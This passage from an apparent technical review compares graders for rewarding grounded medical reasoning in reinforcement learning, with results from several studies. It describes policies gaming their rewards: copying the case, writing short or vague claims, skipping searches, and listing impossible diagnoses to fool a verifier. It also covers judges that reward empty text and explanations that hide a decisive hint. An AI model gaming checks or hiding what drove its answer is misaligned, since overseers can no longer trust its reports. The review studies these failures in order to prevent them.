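Three language models then rated the reasoning behind correct answers on five criteria, each worth up to 2 points. MedCEG scored 8.64 out of 10, and the best of four other medical models scored 7.89. AlphaMed, trained with an answer-only reward, scored 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. In one case about a rare skin condition, the diagnosis appears in the third step of its reasoning, before it compares the options. Human experts rated 500 of the responses, and 73.6% of the automated scores were within half a point of theirs.

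These ratings don't isolate the effect of the graph reward, because MedCEG had already learned to imitate well-organised explanations before GRPO and the comparison did not include the pre-GRPO version.

### Entailment models

Unlike an embedding comparison, an entailment judgement has a direction. "She has exertional breathlessness and swollen ankles" supports "She has exertional breathlessness", but the second statement does not support the first.

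In the medical part of *EvidenceRL*, the policy reads the record of an intensive-care patient with heart disease, lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and explains each one. The researchers removed the diagnostic summaries from the records so the policy could not copy the answers.

The records are long, and comparing an explanation with a whole record at once can exceed the entailment model's input limit or bury the relevant passage. The reward therefore checks each source of evidence separately:

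1. A program takes the patient's main complaint and recent history as background.
2. It joins this background to one other section of the record, such as the physical examination or an imaging report, and repeats this for every section.
3. The entailment model compares each of these texts with the explanation of a diagnosis. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction, so it ranges from −1 to 1.
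4. The program keeps the score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
5. It averages the results for the top three diagnoses and rescales the average to between 0 and 1.

The paper describes the method as a sentence-level check, but its implementation details mention splitting the reasoning into sentences only for a second task, on legal questions. In the medical task, the entailment model appears to process each explanation as a whole.

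Suppose an explanation scores 0.1 against the examination, 0.9 against the imaging report and −0.4 against the electrocardiogram. The program keeps 0.9, which rescales to 0.95. If the electrocardiogram score were −0.85, the explanation would still earn 0.95, even though one source strongly contradicts it. At −0.95, the program would keep that score instead, and the reward would drop to 0.025. A small change in the entailment model's confidence can reduce the reward from nearly full credit to almost none.

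This kind of grader can easily score either sentence about breathlessness on its own, because the note supports the paraphrase and contradicts the negation. It might miss the negation in a longer explanation, where a single score covers the whole paragraph and the other sentences may be well supported.

Entailment also fits observations better than inferences. A record can support the statement that a patient is breathless on exertion, but it may not strictly support the inference that heart failure is likely, because that depends on medical knowledge. In one published example that may show this problem, a supervised model explained a correct diagnosis of heart attack by citing the patient's real troponin level, a sign of heart damage, and a real abnormality on a stress test, but the explanation scored −0.35. The paper prints only part of the explanation, so a sentence it left out may have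 caused the low score.

The team trained several models on 3,700 cases and tested them on 1,000. In the table, F1@3 compares a model's top three diagnoses with the recorded ones. Average grounding is the mean entailment score across all sources, rather than the score from the strongest one.

| Model | Reward | F1@3 | Average grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Before training | 0.370 | 0.453 |
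| | Correctness and format | 0.575 | 0.564 |
| | With grounding added | 0.545 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Before training | 0.442 | 0.343 |
| | Correctness and format | 0.497 | 0.394 |
| | With grounding added | 0.468 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Before training | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| | Correctness and format | 0.542 | 0.258 |
| | With grounding added | 0.493 | 0.380 |

Adding the grounding reward raised grounding in all three models, most in Llama 3.2, from 0.564 to 0.770. It also lowered diagnostic accuracy in all three, by 0.03 to 0.05. The paper calls this a minor trade-off, but Gemma 3 12B lost 0.049, almost two-thirds of the accuracy it had gained from training on correctness.

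The entailment model that supplied the reward also produced the grounding scores, so some of the improvement could come from adapting to that model. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with a different entailment model. With the original grader, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose by 5.3 to 29.8 percentage points across five models. With the new grader, it rose by 1.0 to 16.0 points. The team suggests, plausibly, that the gains were smaller because the second grader had no biomedical pretraining. Every model improved under both graders, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

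### Entailment tied to citations

*MedAgent-R1* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources before it answers. The search tools cover clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, and each result gets a number. The model then summarizes its evidence and must cite at least one result by number for every claim.

The grader compares each claim only with the results it cites. It takes the highest probability of support among them, and a claim without a citation scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward *F* is the average of the scores. If any claim falls short, *F* is −0.5. The full reward is

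$$R=C\,g+0.5\,F+0.2\,V-0.1\,\frac{T}{8}$$

*C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *g* is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. *V* is the share of searches that return something relevant, and *T* is the number of searches, at most eight. The last term discourages the model from collecting many results and citing them all on the chance that one will support the claim.

*MedAgent-R1* rewards a correct answer only if the evidence passes its check, whereas the gates described earlier reward evidence only if the answer is correct.

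Suppose a model makes two relevant searches, answers correctly and writes three claims that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The reward is about 1.62. If the third claim scored 0.6 instead, *F* would be −0.5 and the gate would close, leaving a reward of about −0.08. A wrong answer with the original three claims would earn 0.62, so one weakly supported claim lowers the reward more than a wrong answer does.

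If the note about the woman with heart failure were a search result, the paraphrase would pass with a citation to it and fail without one. The negation would fail either way. The per-claim minimum stops well-supported claims from making up for a false one, which an average over the whole summary would allow. But the grader checks only the evidence summary, so the negation would not lower the score if it appeared in the model's earlier thinking. Leaving out breathlessness altogether would not lower the score either.

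In a published case, the models are asked to choose the first treatment for a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who has had a heart attack. The answer-only model correctly chooses metformin with empagliflozin, but claims without citing a source that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model trained with the full reward looks up the trial and reports the 38% correctly. An exact search for "38%" would accept both answers.

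The table compares versions of the model. Accuracy is the average over four sets of exam questions. The other two measures come from 800 of those questions, for which physicians listed the claims a good summary should contain. GPT-5.5 judged whether the model's claims had support and whether they matched the physicians' claims.

| Version | Accuracy | Unsupported or uncited claims | F1 against physicians' claims |
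|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 69.64% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Answer-only reward | 74.56% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 74.95% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.12% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

This is some of the best evidence that answer-only training can make medical reasoning worse. The model became about 5 points more accurate, but its share of unsupported or uncited claims nearly doubled. The full reward reversed that increase without reducing accuracy. The paper calls this share the "fabrication rate", which is a little misleading because a true statement from the model's memory counts as fabricated if it has no citation.

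The team looked for several ways the model might be exploiting the reward:

- **Searching for its own answer.** A model could word its queries so that the results repeat what it already plans to claim. The average similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, close to the 0.38 after supervised training alone.
- **Making vague claims.** Vague statements are easier to support. The model used 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, slightly more than the answer-only model's 2.1.
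- **Copying.** Overlap with the sources rose only modestly, as described earlier.
- **Ignoring the search results.** When the team replaced the results with irrelevant ones, the model's accuracy fell by 16.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the answer-only model.

These checks are reassuring, although averages could hide reward exploitation in a small share of outputs. The rise in F1 against the physicians' claims also makes it unlikely that the model was just listing safe but trivial facts. Doubling the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1 raised F1 to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell to 74.05%.

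The entailment model makes mistakes. On 200 labelled pairs at the 0.7 threshold, it detected 84.2% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. False alarms matter more under a strict gate, because a single one removes all the credit for a right answer.

Two physicians also reviewed 300 of GPT-5.5's judgements and agreed with 91.3% of them. Most disagreements involved claims that need a short step of medical reasoning. For example, a source might advise against a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the model might claim that a patient with a value of 72 needs no change in dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A strict grader may therefore teach a policy to stay closer to its sources than a physician would require.

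### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a language model judges whether the reasoning meets each one. *FaithMed* uses criteria based on five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. Its models search for evidence before answering, as those in *MedAgent-R1* do.

The team worked with clinicians to write 26 criteria, then tested them on 300 reasoning traces. A program merged criteria that usually gave the same result, removed those that almost every trace passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. After three rounds and a final review by a medical expert, 15 criteria remained, three for each stage.

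Under one criterion for appraising evidence, a claim that cites a retrieved passage must be verifiable from the passage, keep the direction of the relationship described there, and need no unstated inference. Other criteria cover whether the model identifies the findings that decide the answer, or whether it detects when the search results don't address its question.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, scores each step the policy takes as 1 or 0 on every relevant criterion. The criteria for asking a question apply to the first step, those for acquiring evidence apply to each search, and those for assessing the decision apply to the final answer. The appraisal and application criteria apply whenever the policy has just received search results.

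The program then compares each step with others on the same question that followed similar search results. For each criterion, it subtracts the group's average score. If one step out of four identifies the deciding findings, that step gets 0.75 for the criterion and the other three get −0.25. The program combines the scores for all the criteria and standardises them within the group to give a process advantage. The final advantage for step *k* is

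$$A_k=A_{\text{answer}}+0.05\,A_{\text{process},k}$$

As in *GDPO*, standardising the two parts separately keeps the small weight from cancelling out.

The team trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on seven medical benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy with and without prior supervised training on worked examples.

| Model | Reward | No supervised training first | Supervised training first |
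|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| | Answer only | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| | Answer and rubric, one score per output | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| | Answer and rubric, scored at each step | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| 4 billion | No reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| | Answer only | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| | Answer and rubric, one score per output | 56.8% | 57.1% |
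| | Answer and rubric, scored at each step | 61.2% | 59.5% |

Without supervised training, scoring each step raised accuracy over the answer-only reward by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. Giving the whole output a single rubric score barely helped, probably because a poor final assessment then also penalizes a good early search. This is the problem with shared advantages described earlier.

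The gains were much smaller after supervised training, at 1.1 and 2.1 points. The gains also varied by benchmark. More than half of the larger model's 4.7-point gain came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On the health questions from MMLU-Pro, its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

The reasoning scored higher on the rubric after training. The larger model met 48.5% of the appraisal criteria, up from 26.1%, and 19.1% of the assessment criteria, up from 9.0%. But the paper doesn't report these scores for the answer-only models, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rubric. The team also evaluated the policy on the same criteria it was trained to satisfy.

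If the note about breathlessness were a retrieved passage, the appraisal criterion should accept the paraphrase and reject the negation when each cites the passage, because the negation reverses what the passage states. The criterion would not cover the negation without a citation. The judge might miss the error anyway, since the paper's formula lists the judge's inputs as the current step, the latest search results and the criteria, but not the patient's case.

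Several of the other criteria depend on whether the trace contains a certain kind of statement. One requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, explain what counts against it and then abandon it. A policy could learn to write these steps about a diagnosis that was never a serious candidate.

A developer could combine a rubric with reference evidence by writing criteria for each case. One criterion for the heart failure case might be "uses the patient's breathlessness on exertion as evidence for heart failure". A competent judge would accept the paraphrase if the trace used it to support heart failure, and would reject both the negation and a bare quotation of the span. *FaithMed* did not test such criteria, and someone would have to write and check them for every question.

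## Choosing between string matching and semantic graders

A developer with a list of reference evidence has to choose between exact string matching, which rejects correct paraphrases, and a semantic grader, which sometimes accepts text that sounds right but isn't.

| | Exact substring match | Embedding or entailment model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per score | Negligible | Low | High, sometimes comparable to the training itself |
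| Repeatability | Identical every time | Nearly identical while the model stays fixed | Can vary between runs and model versions |
| Ease of audit | Anyone can see which characters matched | Developers can test the scores but can't trace them to a rule | The judge can give reasons, but they may not explain its score |
| False rejections | Synonyms, units, word order | Inferences that need medical knowledge | Usually fewer, but strict judges reject some sound inferences |
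| False acceptances | Negated, dismissed or copied findings | Related but different findings | Vague or plausible-sounding text |
| Likely form of hacking | Copying the case | Making a few safe claims | Writing whatever style or content the judge favours |

String matching works best when the spans are short and appear in the prompt, because the policy can learn to quote them. A developer can trace each remaining error to particular characters and often fix it by adding an accepted wording. The check also stays fixed during training, whereas a grader can become less reliable as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

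Semantic graders are most useful when the evidence is outside the prompt or when the reward should depend on the conclusion drawn from a finding in the trace. They can also reward connections between findings, as Mu and colleagues did.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi give a simple way to combine the two kinds of error. Let ρ⁻ be the share of good outputs that a checker rejects and ρ⁺ the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If *r** is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, the average reward is

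$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺. *J* is therefore the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs. In one test on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so *J* was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so *J* was 0.50.

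Strict matching of medical evidence would probably do worse than that rule-based checker. If it missed half of the sound evidence and accepted 5% of the unsound evidence, *J* would be 0.45, slightly below the language model's. Graders can also be too strict. Another model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

This calculation assumes that errors are random. In one experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, researchers made the checker accept any output containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

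A policy can exploit a simple coverage reward every time by copying the case, so rewarding this is a dangerous error. An answer reward limits the damage, because the policy still needs the right diagnosis to earn full reward.

Semantic graders have exploitable errors too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language-model judges often rewarded responses with no real content. Graders can also reward wording instead of logic. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that scored its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

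*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared checkers for mathematics and found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed tests but more vulnerable to hacking during training. It recommends classifiers over verifiers that write out a judgement, because the classifiers were much harder to exploit.

### Four claim checkers in one medical system

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four checkers while keeping the policy, the search tool and the reward weights the same. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model searches medical literature and writes a free-text answer to a health question. The checker splits the answer into claims and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one, contradict it or do neither (neutral). The reward is

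$$R=B\,(1+\varphi)+P$$

*B* is a base reward for matching a reference answer and being long enough, and *P* is a penalty for bad formatting or very short answers. A supported claim scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5. The program multiplies each score by the checker's confidence, and φ is the average of these weighted scores over all claims.

In the table, BERTScore measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a physician's answer, and token F1 measures the word overlap between the two.

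| Checker used in training | Claims labelled as supported | BERTScore | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B, scoring by word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Local classifier trained on clinical entailment | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini extracts claims, Meditron scores them | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o-mini does both | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

The untrained model had a BERTScore of 0.538.

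The Meditron checker labeled over 97% of claims neutral. That kept φ close to zero, so the policy learned from the base reward alone. Yet a fine-tuned version of Meditron had reached 81.2% accuracy on a fixed entailment test, close to the local classifier's 84.1% on a different test. Part of the problem was that the system cut retrieved passages to 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 increased the share of claims labeled supported from 0% to 35.7%. But the local classifier gave a useful mix of labels on the same claims and passages without the longer limit.

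GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, partly because its instructions discouraged neutral labels. The policy then found one shortcut after another:

| Shortcut | Result | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for very short answers |
| No searching | 98% of answers used no search | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| Short answers again | Average length fell to 141 characters | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by difficulty |
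| Answers in Chinese | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Instruction to answer in English |

The formula helps explain the short answers. Since φ is an average, one safe claim scores as well as ten. The base reward also gives full credit for length at 80 characters, so a 130-character answer loses nothing. Evidence coverage encourages longer answers.

The base reward also did little to discourage wrong answers. A free-text answer almost never matches the reference exactly, and typical word overlap was only about 0.2. With the published weights, this overlap adds about 0.05 to the base reward, while reaching 80 characters adds 0.17, so the checker was mostly multiplying a reward for length.

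Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal produces better answers than a strong one. The local classifier did have the best scores, but the evidence for this explanation is weak:

- **The differences are tiny.** The classifier's BERTScore was only 0.001 above that of the checker that gave no signal and 0.009 above GPT-4o-mini's. Each result comes from one training run, and Ji and colleagues accept that the second gap could be noise.
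- **Nearly identical rewards gave different results.** A checker that labels almost everything neutral should have about the same effect as one with a weight of zero. The first gave 0.599 and the second 0.576.
- **The ranking depends on the weight.** When the team halved the weight on the checker, the GPT-4o-mini version scored 0.547 and the classifier version 0.531. Doubling the weight also put GPT-4o-mini ahead, by 0.584 to 0.545.
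- **Other models behaved differently.** With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the classifier version scored 0.521 and the no-signal version 0.597. With Qwen3-4B, the classifier labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, a strong signal, but the series of shortcuts did not appear.

The paper also reports the same BERTScore, format rate and support rate for two different checkers in two tables, so at least one entry may be wrong.

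The warning about fixed tests is better supported, because the gap between 0% and 54% on the same claims is too large to be noise. Tanna and Jindal's results also support it. Before training, they measured how well each part of their reward correlated with correct answers, and found 0.38 for the concept score and 0.31 for the judge. Yet the model did worse when trained without the judge than when trained without the concept score. Early in training, the outputs were often too incoherent for the program to find any medical concepts, so the concept score gave the model little to learn from.

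Developers should therefore test a checker on outputs from the policy they plan to train, and keep testing as the policy changes. For string matching, they could count the groups whose outputs differ in coverage, since the evidence reward only affects those groups.

### A verifier that accepted vague diagnoses

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model first lists possible diagnoses and requests tests, then uses the results to choose a final diagnosis. A 32-billion-parameter language model serves as the verifier, judging whether the list includes the correct diagnosis and whether the tests would help distinguish the candidates.

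If the correct diagnosis is number *i* on a list of *m*, the diagnosis reward is

$$R_d=\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how quickly the reward falls with rank. The team set τ to 0.8 in the first round, so the correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.71 if it is first on a list of five, 0.20 if it is second, and 1 if it is the only diagnosis listed.

The policy learned to exploit the verifier in two ways. It added rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also used descriptions broad enough to fit many diseases, which the verifier tended to accept. The formula encourages vague answers because one broad category can earn the full reward if the verifier counts it as a match.

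Hua and colleagues added two checks to the verifier's instructions. **Conflict detection** flags diagnoses that don't exist or clearly contradict the correct one. **Differential-as-mirror** compares a proposed diagnosis with the list of similar diseases that the original physicians considered, and treats it as too vague if it fits most of them. An output that fails either check loses the diagnosis reward and a further 0.3.

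These are sensible remedies, but the study doesn't report how often the policy exploited the verifier before and after the change. Only 384 of the 959 cases had a list of similar diseases, so the check for vagueness had nothing to compare against in the other 60%. In one published case from the trained model, the correct diagnosis was Kaposi sarcoma. The model's first list omitted it, and eight of the ten entries began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic epithelial tumor".

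The model still improved overall. Its first list included the correct diagnosis in 64.8% of test cases, compared with 49.6% for a model of the same size after supervised training. After receiving the test results, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 38.2% of cases, compared with 30.1% for the supervised model. Three language models, none of which had been the training verifier, scored the answers. They agreed fairly well with a human expert on 50 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for the first list and 0.65 for the final diagnosis (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

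An exact search for the correct diagnosis would reject "metastatic tumor" without special instructions. But it would also reject valid synonyms and could not judge whether the requested tests were useful.

The verifier required a lot of compute. Training took about 40 hours on eight GPUs, four of which ran only the verifier. Without the check on requested tests, training took about 28 hours. A 7-billion-parameter verifier nearly halved the compute needed for judging but made serious errors, such as miscounting positions on the list.

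Stricter semantic graders can instead reject sound claims that lack a source. *G-CARL* (2026) trains models to explain medical reports to patients. It gives each claim two verdicts, to avoid penalising accepted medical knowledge for which the search found no source and to discourage true but irrelevant claims.

### Comparing rewards on the same task

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to judge whether a scan is appropriate for a patient. They used about 1,800 examples from American College of Radiology guidelines, which rate each scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. The guidelines also explain each rating, and the team used these explanations as reference reasoning.

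One version of the reward used a small language model to score the reasoning from 0 to 1. Another used embeddings to find the sentence in the model's output most similar to each reference sentence, then averaged the similarities. This version gave the score only when the answer was correct.

| Reward | Macro F1 | Reasoning score (out of 10) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 33.5% | 5.64 | 1.0 |
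| Same, with research abstracts in the prompt | 45.6% | 7.28 | 1.2 |
| Abstracts and language-model evaluator | 52.7% | 7.57 | 1.8 |
| Abstracts and embedding score | 51.6% | 7.67 | 1.3 |

Macro F1 averages the model's performance across the three ratings. The last two versions did not differ significantly, but the evaluator added 50% to the training time of the version with abstracts, while the embedding score added about 8%.

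On four conditions absent from the training data, the evaluator version scored higher than the embedding version with the guideline's own references, 46.6% to 44.5%. With articles the system found itself, the embedding version scored higher, 45.9% to 43.8%.

This is good evidence that a semantic score that takes little compute can sometimes replace a language-model evaluator. But the comparison is confounded because only the embedding score depended on a correct answer. The evaluator had 1.8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have done better. The study also didn't include a string-matching reward.

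*Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines word, concept and meaning rewards to train HiMed-3B, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The word reward measures runs of words shared with the reference report. The concept reward combines two other measures of word overlap with a capped bonus for terms from medical vocabularies. A term must match a vocabulary entry exactly to earn the bonus, but it doesn't have to appear in the reference report. The meaning reward comes from a 30-billion-parameter verifier that scores accuracy, relevance and completeness. All three rewards assess the report, not a reasoning trace.

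The table gives ROUGE-L overlap with the reference reports on three collections of X-rays.

| Rewards used | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| Word | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.263 |
| Concept | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.289 |
| Meaning | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.288 |
| Word and concept | 0.258 | 0.138 | 0.301 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.319 |

ROUGE-L favours the word and concept rewards because it measures shared wording and is itself part of the concept reward, so the meaning reward's low score on MIMIC-CXR doesn't show that its reports were medically worse. Adding the meaning reward to the other two gave a more informative result, a small rise in overlap of 0.013 to 0.019 on all three collections.

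The verifier's size also mattered here. With verifiers of 7 or 8 billion parameters, overlap on CheXpert was 0.133 to 0.135, slightly below the 0.138 without a verifier.

Wang and colleagues start with most of the weight on the word and concept rewards, then gradually shift it until the verifier has 90%. In one early report, the model wrote that the patient had "diffuse interstitial opacities" and also that the "lungs are clear". The report still earned a high word reward, and the team attributes the contradiction to the model stacking medical terms to collect reward. A later report, written after the verifier's weight had increased, was consistent.

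The shifting weights raised a measure of medical accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 0.525, with fixed equal weights, to 0.544. The gain is modest, and one pair of reports isn't enough to tell how often the contradictions occurred.

### Combining strings and graders

A developer can search for each span first and send only the misses to a semantic grader. Eight outputs with four spans each need 32 checks. If the search finds 20 spans, the grader judges only the other 12. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends this kind of hybrid when rules alone miss too many correct answers.

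But sending only the misses to a grader does nothing about negated or copied spans, because the search has already accepted them. To catch those, the developer would have to send the matches to the grader instead. Suppose a search wrongly rejects 40% of sound evidence and accepts 5% of unsound evidence, while a grader rejects 10% and accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, the combinations work out like this:

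| Method | False rejections | False acceptances | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Grader alone | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Accept if either accepts | 4% | 24% | 0.72 |
| Accept only if both accept | 46% | 1% | 0.53 |

The third method has the highest *J*, but it gives the policy two checks to exploit. The fourth is harder to exploit but rejects almost half of the sound evidence. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both checks may misjudge an unusual paraphrase. Adding more judges may help less than expected for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language models used as judges provide only about two independent votes.

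Another option is to **use string matching for the reward and a semantic grader for audits**. The grader's scores don't enter the reward, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting them. Auditing also requires far fewer judgements. At four spans per output, grading 150,000 training outputs would take 600,000 judgements, while auditing 200 outputs at each of 20 points during training would take 16,000.

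If string coverage rises but the grader's scores for how the traces use the evidence do not, the policy is probably just repeating the evidence. The developer can then stop training or change the reward. This protection weakens if the developer repeatedly picks the version with the best audit score, because that selects for whatever raises the score, even if the evidence is used no better. Clinicians should therefore check a small sample that neither method has influenced.

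For most medical questions with evidence in the prompt, it seems better to start by training with string matching and auditing the results with a semantic grader. String matching takes little compute, and an audit can detect its main weakness. If the evidence is outside the prompt, string matching may reject so much valid evidence that the policy has too little to learn from, and the reward would have to include a grader.

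### What a fair test would require

A direct comparison would train copies of one model with exact matching, a semantic grader and a hybrid. They should share the same:

- questions and lists of reference evidence
- answer reward, and the same rule for whether wrong answers can earn evidence reward
- prompt, including any instruction to quote the case
- number of outputs per question, training steps and length limit

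The researchers should tune the weight of each evidence reward separately, with the same number of trials for each. Equal weights would not ensure a fair comparison, because one score may vary much more than another. The researchers should also give each method the same total computing time, since string matching would leave more of it for training.

Each version needs several training runs. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, and at around 75% accuracy the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 3.4 percentage points, if their errors are independent. This margin is larger than many of the gains from evidence rewards, and it doesn't include variation between training runs.

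Clinicians should judge the reasoning without knowing which reward produced each trace. A grader that no version was trained against should judge it too. *MedAgent-R1*'s checks for vague claims and copying would be useful for all the versions.

No published medical study seems to have compared string matching with a semantic grader as rewards for reasoning. Tanna and Jindal come closest. They used the same model and data for each reward and ran each three times, but they compared concept matching with a judge and scored answers instead of reasoning. Ji and colleagues compared only semantic checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares rules with model-based verifiers during training, but only on mathematical answers.

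## Whether a quoted finding was used in the reasoning

When a program finds "ejection fraction of 60%" in a trace about the woman with heart failure, a developer might take the match as evidence for three different claims:

- **Mention:** the trace contains the finding.
- **Support:** the finding is a good reason for the answer.
- **Cause:** the policy gave the answer because of the finding.

A string match shows only that the policy quoted a finding. It doesn't show whether the finding supports the answer, which depends on medicine, or whether the finding caused the answer, which depends on how the policy reached it. The ejection fraction supports the diagnosis even if the policy had already reached it from the woman's age and breathlessness. A misleading hint in the prompt can cause an answer without supporting it.

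A model can be good at mentioning findings but poor at using them, as were the general language models that Shin and Kim tested on hospital records. Their matcher found support in the record for 94% of the evidence bullets from Llama 3.3 70B and 56% of those from their own model, GLoC-EHR. But Llama's AUROC was 0.549, compared with 0.866 for GLoC-EHR. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance. Llama read the record as text and could copy lines from it, while GLoC-EHR received it only as vectors.

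### Recovering the answer from the evidence

A developer can test whether the cited evidence supports the answer by giving a second model that evidence, without the case or the rest of the trace, and asking it for the answer. "Exertional breathlessness" alone fits asthma, anaemia and many other conditions, but the four spans from the heart failure note together point to one diagnosis.

As in *MAVEN*'s screen for training questions, the developer has to compare the result with how well the second model does without any evidence, because that model may guess a common diagnosis.

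The test scores the list as a whole, so an irrelevant fifth finding could pass along with four good ones. Removing one finding at a time would expose it, but would also make a good finding look useless if another supported the same conclusion. The test also only measures what influences the second model, and that influence may not be medically sound.

### Changing the case or the trace

To test whether a quoted finding affected the answer, a developer has to change the note or the trace and see whether the answer changes. For example, changing the ejection fraction in the note from 60% to 30% should change the diagnosis to heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. If it does, the answer depends on that number, but the sentence about it in the trace may not have affected the answer. To test the sentence, the developer can delete it and make the policy answer from the remaining trace.

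An unchanged answer does not prove that a finding was irrelevant, because the remaining findings may be enough to support the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. For example, the edit might have confused the model.

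In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 MedQA questions and explain their reasoning. For each step in an explanation, they blanked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They conclude that the explanations were often unfaithful. However, exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a careful doctor might also give the same answer after most of the deletions.

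They also say that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their figures contradict this. For ChatGPT-5, the share of deletions that corrected a wrong answer was 28 percentage points higher than the share that made a right answer wrong. But the model had answered only eight questions wrongly before the deletions, and its overall accuracy fell by 2 points after them.

Their test with hints is more convincing. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A trace that omits the hint could still quote every span on an evidence list, even though the hint determined the answer.

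Replacing all the evidence at once, instead of one step at a time, would leave less redundancy but could not show which findings the model had used.

### What answer-only training did to reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure for each kind of test and tracks both during training.

**Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR)** measures how much the trace affects the answer. A program cuts the trace off after each token and makes the model answer early. Let *p*_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*_T the probability after all *T* tokens. Then

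$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is close to 0. If the probability is 0.3 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is about 0.30 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.15.

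Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning trace. A program removes the answer from the trace, and a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then works out the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The formula does not compare either answer with the correct one, so bad reasoning can still score 1.

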